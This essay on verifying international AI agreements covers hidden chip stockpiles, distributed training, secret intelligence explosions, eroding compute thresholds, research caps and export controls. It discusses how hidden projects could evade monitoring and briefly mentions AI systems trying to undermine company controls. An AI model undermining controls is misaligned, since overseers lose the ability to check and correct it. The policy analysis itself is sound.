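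Agencies would also combine methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, infrared images, social media posts and inspections of suspicious sites, but says that a well-hidden site with strong security could still escape detection. If three methods each miss half of all hidden sites, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in eight. In practice the failures would be related, because a government careful enough to defeat one method would probably have prepared for the others.

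The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could divert without being caught, as part of Plan A, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States looks for them competently. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion with the forecasters, reports with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

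A small share can still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.4% would be 2.8 million. The median estimate of 1.5 million is more than Colossus 2 has today, but it doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project after the chips disappear. Part of the scenario involves a smaller hidden project, with about 500,000.

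Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the forecasters think a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. This estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, a hidden project with 500,000 chips has 1/200 as much compute. Making up that difference through better algorithms alone would take 4.8 years if they improved threefold each year, or 2.3 years if they improved tenfold.

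The forecasters have reasons to expect slower progress, since a project with few chips can run few experiments and the agreement would restrict the research it could copy. If the limits on research failed, the hidden project could become dangerous in much less than the forecast decade.

### How the traces shrink

Better algorithms make a project easier to hide because they reduce the number of chips it needs. Suppose a capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the low end of the earlier estimate for matching existing capabilities, a project would need 10,000 after one year and 1,000 after two. It would go from very conspicuous to smaller than anything Clymer's program detected. If the compute needed fell threefold a year instead, the same reduction would take a little over four years.

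The faster rate applies only to catching up. A secret project trying to move ahead of everyone else would probably need far more compute, which makes it harder to hide.

Smuggling makes it harder for investigators to use records to trace chips to their owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

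A smuggled chip may still end up in a large, visible data center, because most buyers want to use the chips commercially. But before inspections begin, a government could collect chips that have no sales record, which would endanger an agreement.

Estimates of a country's total compute don't solve this problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented capacity abroad, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from how much work Chinese AI systems do and reaches 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second estimate involves a good deal of guessing, and its author already knew the first. Even a 5% error in the 2.7 million total would be 135,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a hidden cluster larger than Horinger.

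Distributed training spreads one training run over several sites. Developers usually put the chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Methods that need less communication make it more practical to train a model at sites far apart, none of which has to look like a frontier data center. *The Closing Window* treats this as one of the main ways someone could use a lot of compute to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

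But spreading a project out also gives investigators more chances to find part of it. If a project has 100 sites and each has an independent 2% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that somebody finds at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If a project is split across several small clusters, the discovery of one might not expose the rest, since a small cluster could have an innocent explanation. But more sites mean more staff, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

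*The Closing Window* suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, and having internet providers help look for unusual data transfers. A lower threshold means inspecting many more places, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. A determined state might also disguise its data transfers.

### Secrecy inside a company

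An AI company can keep a project secret much more easily by running it in a data center that everyone already knows about. Anthropic and OpenAI both used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. Outsiders could have known exactly how many chips each company had without knowing what those models could do.

The extreme version would be a software-only intelligence explosion that the public learns about afterwards. A company might want secrecy because its best model could be more valuable for doing research than as a product. Announcing success might also push rivals to go faster, or lead the government to stop the project or take it over. The government might want secrecy too, to keep the technology from a rival state.

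Automation would make a large AI project easier to hide. Large projects usually leak through people, and AI workers are easier to control. A company can keep them on its own computers, record everything they do and erase their memories. A few senior researchers might direct thousands of AI workers while most of the human staff worked on something else.

The most practical obstacle to hiding a large AI project is paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company spending that much needs revenue or very patient investors. It could keep selling its older models, but probably not for long if rivals kept releasing better ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that released nothing new for a year would probably be selling something worse than its customers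 could download for free. Secret contracts with a government or a few rich clients could replace some of the lost income.

Customers also provide information that helps a company improve its models, although this matters less if the company mainly wants an AI good at AI research. Staff are a more serious obstacle to secrecy. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so a company can't yet dismiss most of its researchers and continue at the same speed. Many of those who remain would notice a dramatic acceleration.

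People have heard so many bold claims about AI that they might dismiss an employee's warning if it came without documents or records of what the model had done. Outsiders might also notice that a company had far more chips than its customers could be using. To confirm this, they would need to know how many people use the company's models and how much compute each answer takes, and companies rarely publish either.

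Steady acceleration inside a company could look like a jump to everyone else. This weakens another objection, that progress would be gradual and so there would be no sudden event to hide. If a company always releases models six months after it starts using them, the delay normally hides six months of progress. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay hides as much progress as used to take a year.

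A critic adds that if only one or two companies could produce an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch. That seems right, but those governments may not tell the public. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out too, so the secret might be kept mainly from citizens and smaller countries.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a similar outcome in one of its three scenarios. A very powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. This would break with the current Chinese habit of releasing models quickly.

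A completely secret intelligence explosion seems unlikely, because a company would have to pay for it and keep everyone who knew about it quiet. Hiding the best model's abilities for a few months is much easier, and companies already do this routinely. That might be enough to hide an explosion that lasted only a few months.

### What outsiders can see inside companies

Companies publish some evidence of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside companies. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. This is evidence that AI can do a useful research task,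 but it doesn't show how much time researchers were spending on it.

Anthropic's best-known figure, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, doesn't show how much AI speeds up its research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, AI could write nearly all the code without speeding up research very much. It would help if companies also published how they divide research spending between people and compute, how their researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to undermine the company's controls.

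The companies would still choose what to publish, but embedded assessors can check some of it. These assessors work for an outside organisation and have continuing access to a company's staff and internal information. Anthropic compares the six METR employees it admitted in October to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

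In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses an agreed subject and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same problem. But depending on how OpenAI divides the subjects, no single assessor might see enough to recognise a general acceleration.

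Access of this kind can reveal things that satellite images can't, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report shows. An embedded assessor could also learn of a powerful model months before its release, if the company discloses the model and it falls within the agreed subject. The right to ask for a delay could be a bigger weakness than it appears. At today's pace, a report three months late is still useful, but during an intelligence explosion it might come out after the most important decisions have been made.

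## Limits on training compute and chips

Most proposals for restricting frontier AI start with hardware, because governments can count chips much more easily than ideas. Chips come from a few factories and fill conspicuous buildings. Unlike a country that sells a chip, a researcher who explains an idea still has it, and the conversation leaves nothing for an inspector to find. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a hardware limit that rules out some dangerous capability today may permit it in a few years.

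### How the limits work

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Current laws usually require the developer to publish, test or report, and training above the threshold remains legal. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and the hours they will run.

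A cap uses the same measurement to ban training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a strict version for an international agreement. States would also move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes small training runs more powerful. Existing models could keep running. The cap depends on these other measures because a government with 50,000 unregistered chips could exceed it in secret, and better training methods could let a few hundred registered chips produce the models it is meant to prevent.

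Export controls limit the supply of chips but do not restrict how they are used. Under these controls, a government forbids companies to sell certain chips to certain countries without a licence. This reduces a rival's total compute but does not cap the compute used to train any one model.

### How fast a threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP of training compute today, and better algorithms divide the requirement by g each year. After t years, it takes

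C / g^t

A capability that is out of reach under a threshold T comes within reach once C / g^t = T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) / ln g

years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP, or about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at the useful speed in the earlier examples.

| Yearly reduction, g | FLOP needed after three years | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Months for each tenfold reduction |
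|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 | 25 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 29 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 9 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for 13 days | 7 |

Even at the slowest rate, the site needed for the run shrinks within three years from one that satellites would probably find to one they would probably miss. The right value of g depends on the purpose of the limit. If a government wants to stop others from copying a dangerous capability that already exists, the catch-up rate of ten- to twentyfold applies. If it wants to stop anyone from reaching a new capability, the slower rate of progress at the leading edge matters more.

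The last row is probably too pessimistic for a period as long as three years. If developers use about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla ratio, 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 900 billion parameters, and 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP trains one with about 2 billion. To match the larger model, the smaller one would have to hold all the knowledge in the larger one. Some skills may fit, but broad expert knowledge seems very unlikely to.

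The formula also uses the same g for runs of every size, which probably overstates the erosion for small actors. Davidson gives an invented example of a method that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Methods like this contribute less as the requirement falls and runs get smaller. If g is 6 until the requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP and 2 after that, the next hundredfold reduction takes 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

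A low cap on training compute offers less protection against progress from better data, because better datasets help even very small runs. The cap would therefore hold back an isolated group for much longer than a group with good public data and an account with an AI company.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 threshold

In 2023, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a level no publicly known model had reached. If algorithms have since improved threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods, so the same threshold exempts runs with up to 27 times as much effective compute.

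In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less compute to train than the 10^26 FLOP threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had taken much less. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports the statement. McCandlish added that AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic.

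The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, about how companies could measure progress in order to slow it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, and much of that compute is left out when only the operations in one training run are counted.

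McCandlish didn't name the models or give a total for each. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case matching it would now take 10^26 FLOP.

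Nesov's numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, the reply is only modestly reassuring. At a rate of tenfold a year, a factor of three takes about six months to make up. But a run just below 10^26 FLOP still needs a data centre that inspectors could probably find. The disclosure therefore undermines the legal threshold more than it undermines the idea of finding frontier training runs, at least for now. A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be more worrying, because 5,800 H100 chips could train it in 100 days, and a site of that size may look like an ordinary commercial building.

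McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training as well as the first stage of training. It is less clear how Anthropic would count the compute used for a larger model that helped to train a smaller one. If some of the smaller Claude models were trained with help from larger ones, a rival without such a larger model could not match them with the same amount of compute.

### What the laws cover

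California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention compute used to train a teacher model or run failed experiments. 机器之心 notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

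A company that trains one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer under SB 53. If its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only for models above the threshold. A large AI company could therefore fall under the law because of one model and owe no release report for another that is nearly as capable but below the threshold. McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because the rules relied only on the 10^26 threshold.

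From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but any change would require the legislature to act.

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold as a starting point. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

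The tenfold reduction would offset a little over two years of algorithmic progress if progress is threefold a year, or about one year if it is tenfold. Anthropic also proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed capability, each review would have to lower it by another factor of g, and after a few years the threshold would cover university projects and small companies. Anthropic expects to replace compute with measures of capability before then.

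Critics think a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already too low. In October, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that used this threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. His concern is reasonable, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 an hour for an H100, and a well-funded start-up can afford that.

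But Anthropic's June proposal also requires that the developer earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* predicts that only a handful of companies will meet both conditions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. If the bill keeps the financial tests, a start-up with one $14 million model will be exempt. These tests also stay useful for longer than a FLOP threshold, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a capable model but doesn't directly change what a developer earns or spends. Their weakness is that a small developer's cheap model can still be dangerous.

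Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden its competitors, but this proposal might burden Anthropic most. McCandlish believes that more of Anthropic's models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26 because the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, and considers that acceptable.

### Capping all research compute

A government could also limit the total compute a company uses to improve AI. This would cover the experiments, artificial data and repeated smaller runs that a limit on single runs misses. Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss what such a limit should count in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. The simplest option is to count all of a company's work. They prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, so that a company can use its spare compute for safety. They also prefer to let outsiders keep using the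 company's models, so that people outside the company know what the models can do.

Exempting some kinds of research would give companies a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up progress. They largely ignore activities that use little compute. That makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it assumes that research using little compute contributes little to progress, which is doubtful.

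### The compute behind past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined that assumption. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and estimated the combined speed of the chips they ran on. The speeds below are in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100's speed by this measure is about 1,000, which is its theoretical maximum and higher than its useful speed.

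| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for the experiments | Speed of the chips, in TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data in and out of a chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
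| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments behind the Transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips. Developing ZeRO, by contrast, took many chips but hardly any calculation, because it only required showing that a model too big for one chip could run across many, which takes a few steps rather than a full training run. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute in this sense.

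Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap. One limits the total operations a researcher or company can use, perhaps with a new allowance each month, and the other limits the speed of the hardware they can own. A cap on operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict, since training GPT-2 took tens of thousands of times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP.

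Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could also adapt to caps by stopping unpromising experiments early or running the same chips for longer. At the useful speed in the earlier examples, eight H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, far more than any experiment in the table used.

The evidence has important gaps. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea may not show that it works in large models. Others then have to show that it does, using much more compute. The catalogue also excludes closed companies' secret methods and everything in post-training. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers actually used, though they might have managed with less.

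Counting innovations also gives minor improvements the same weight as major ones. In the MIT group's analysis of progress up to 2023, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain. The Transformer's original experiments fit easily under both caps. The Chinchilla study's final model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it alone took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times more than GPT-2. A strict cap would have allowed researchers to invent the Transformer, but perhaps not to learn how to use it well at scale.

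Caps may also become more effective over time. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute needed grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Computing speed per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research noticeably. However, researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more of it.

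### A forecast in which compute limits research

A second study reaches a very different conclusion because it assumes that compute is what limits research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, if compute grew more slowly. They start with two equations:

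Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation is Jones's model of innovation again, with λ and β as before, but research effort now consists entirely of compute. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments take constant shares of a company's compute, the result is

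growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that doubling the training compute raises the time horizon by 37%. Everything else on the right is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast too.

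Suppose the time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025. Reaching a working month of 167 hours then takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate halves, each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months, and the same progress takes 8.6 years. The delay is longer for more distant goals because more of the progress happens at the slower rate.

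The published forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown moves the predicted date for AI to reach a one-month time horizon with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Methods are nearly the same within each family, so the model predicts a straight line between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon, with the same slope for both families. A shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for the balance of model size and data. The lines bend slightly at the top. If the bend is real, larger models gain less from extra compute, and a slowdown causes longer delays. The forecast delay for a one-week time horizon would then grow from two years to seven.

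This test supports the link between training compute and ability. It doesn't test whether experiments limit the discovery of better algorithms, which the forecast depends on. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. In a version where human researchers also contribute, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still leaves out AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company's staff.

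Later evidence has cast some doubt on the model. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its newer tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, so the forecast's dates are already outdated. According to the equation, compute should also have been growing almost twice as fast as before, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, which would support part of the model. Alternatively, AI labour may now contribute substantially to progress.

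The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because even in the compute-limited model a freeze would not stop progress at once. Suppose research compute stops growing, β is 1, and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. The second equation then adds the same amount to A every year instead of multiplying it. After three years A is 4.8 times its starting value, compared with 43 times if the 3.5-fold yearly growth had continued. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of the freeze would then take 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10^24.

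A freeze on research compute could greatly slow the erosion of a threshold if experiments are the bottleneck. If Barnett is right that many useful ideas need little compute, or if AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, the threshold would erode much faster despite the freeze. A cap on final training runs alone would do less in either case, because companies could use the saved compute for experiments.

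### Losses of control that governments could reverse

Governments may want to keep the option of a strict limit without imposing one now. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take this option away and assesses how hard each would be to undo. The table shows those that concern hardware, thresholds and dangerous models.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes |
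| Governments lose track of existing chips | With difficulty |
| Governments lose track of new chip production | With difficulty |
| Training spreads over many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Algorithms keep improving, or a far more efficient approach appears | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

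Failed monitoring is the easiest failure to repair because the chips are still in known buildings. In the worst case, a country could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power, but it would then lose the use of them even for harmless models.

Lost chips are harder to control. Determined governments might find a few large hidden stockpiles, but Barnett thinks wide distribution among many small owners could be effectively permanent. Old chips wear out, which would gradually restore some control, but better algorithms would offset this by making each surviving chip more useful. New chips are easier to track. They come from a few large factories, and a way of making them without those factories would probably take decades to mature.

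The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Some developments also make others worse. For example, a better algorithm is much more dangerous if there are many untracked chips to run it on. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so a government could wait too long without knowing it at the time. Barnett therefore recommends taking inexpensive steps now: tracking chips, keeping chip-making equipment in countries that would accept inspections, and developing monitoring methods that a hostile state can't defeat.

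### Running a dangerous model

Barnett puts dangerous models in the worst category because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Including their share of a data centre's cooling, those chips draw about 17 kilowatts, roughly 1/600 of the power used by the smallest sites the satellite study could reliably find. Running more copies takes more chips, but even a single running copy of a model that can design a biological weapon may be dangerous.

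Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Training normally places copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer has access to all of this equipment and could keep a copy more easily than a thief could steal one. A rival government would have to take the developer's word that the model was gone, even if the developer had been honest.

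Once such a model exists, a government that wants to contain it has to monitor what chips are running as well as what they are training. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, or allow chips to run only approved models. Either approach would have to cover clusters of a dozen chips, which are far more numerous than large data centres. If the developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies before anyone can respond.

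Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, so a model good enough at AI research would count even if it could not harm anyone directly. Such a model could also improve algorithms through inference alone, making the training threshold less effective without any illegal training run. By this definition, the best time to impose a cap is before AI can automate AI research, and progress at Anthropic suggests that there may not be much time left.

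Inference can also weaken a training threshold, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold may become dangerous if it can spend much longer on each problem. This risk is easier to control if the longer runs need a great deal of compute, because the model then has to run in a large data centre that inspectors may already be watching.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. For several years Chinese companies could avoid part of the restriction by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Because the chips stayed outside China, renting them involved no export to China.

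A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say that if Moonshot lost access to these chips entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more.

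That would increase its distance from the frontier, but not double it. If Moonshot always released models two months behind the frontier, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and released one every six months, its newest model would be five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average would be eight months. The true increase could be larger, since a company with fewer chips might also release models that are further behind.

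The formula from the Institute for Progress estimate gives a similar answer. If a Chinese company rents half of its compute abroad and loses access to that half, an American rival's compute advantage rises from 16-fold to 32-fold, which adds about three months to the Chinese company's lag. This is a modest delay for one company, but it could matter while AI research is accelerating.

Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on the discovery of better algorithms, because rival states already have enough chips for most of the experiments in the catalogue. DeepSeek's own researchers developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3, which fits this view. Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so the true share is probably lower. In the compute-limited model, by contrast, fewer chips mean fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress, as well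 as smaller models.

The new rule also conflicts with part of Barnett's advice on keeping chips countable. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent, because rented chips stay in large data centres that are easy to track. Cutting off rental gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to smuggle chips or buy them from Huawei. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so losing rental access would slow these companies for some time. But the United States can't count or switch off a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia as easily as an Nvidia chip in a rented data centre in Malaysia.

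## Limits on research, measured capability and release

A cap on compute does not limit algorithmic progress, so several proposals instead restrict things such as research, the measured quality of a model, or the dates on which a company may train and use it.

### Restrictions on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete plan of this kind, a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025,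 outside a monitored facility. The 10^24 FLOP limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Even these limits would allow a lot of research. At the useful speed in the earlier examples, 16 H100s, the largest legal unmonitored cluster, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is enough for about 200 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on spreading a training run over many sites. Some related research could continue under supervision.

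Forbidden research is hard to define because the same work often has several uses. A way to run models on fewer chips reduces customers' bills but also lets a hidden project run more copies. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models safer, and it then helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A narrow ban would miss such work, while a broad one would stop much harmless research and some safety research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher leaves the definition open and asks how governments could check compliance with whatever they decide to ban.

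Scher lists 28 ways to check for violations. Inspectors could work full-time at known AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could screen a company's code and experiment records for new training methods and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not have to read trade secrets. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that no declared research explains. Governments would rely more on informants to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

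These checks have gaps. A company might leave some of its code out of the screening, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But governments may not need to find every small experiment, since researchers usually have to confirm an idea in larger runs that are easier to detect. A legal ban would also drive away most researchers and investors. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

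If progress is proportional to effort, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would then shrink to between 1% and 12% a year. If progress depends on the square root of effort, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the gain would be between 12% and 42%. Either rate would erode a compute threshold much more slowly. But the guess depends on credible enforcement, and a government's own law would hardly deter it from running a secret project.

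Limits on AI research also depend on people doing the research. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can now advance the frontier, and governments can threaten them with prison, interview them or pay them to inform. A state with a model that can do AI research could make thousands of copies of it. Threats of prison would not deter the copies, and none of them would inform a foreign government. A small enough model might run on consumer hardware.

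Automation would make inspections easier at companies that accept them. AI workers can leave a complete record of what they do, which another AI system can search, and reading that record raises fewer legal objections than monitoring employees. Hidden projects would not accept inspections, so Scher also includes measures to stop developers from creating or spreading models that can do AI research. Once many people have the weights of such a model, a ban aimed at human researchers would achieve much less.

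### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting models according to how well they predict text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

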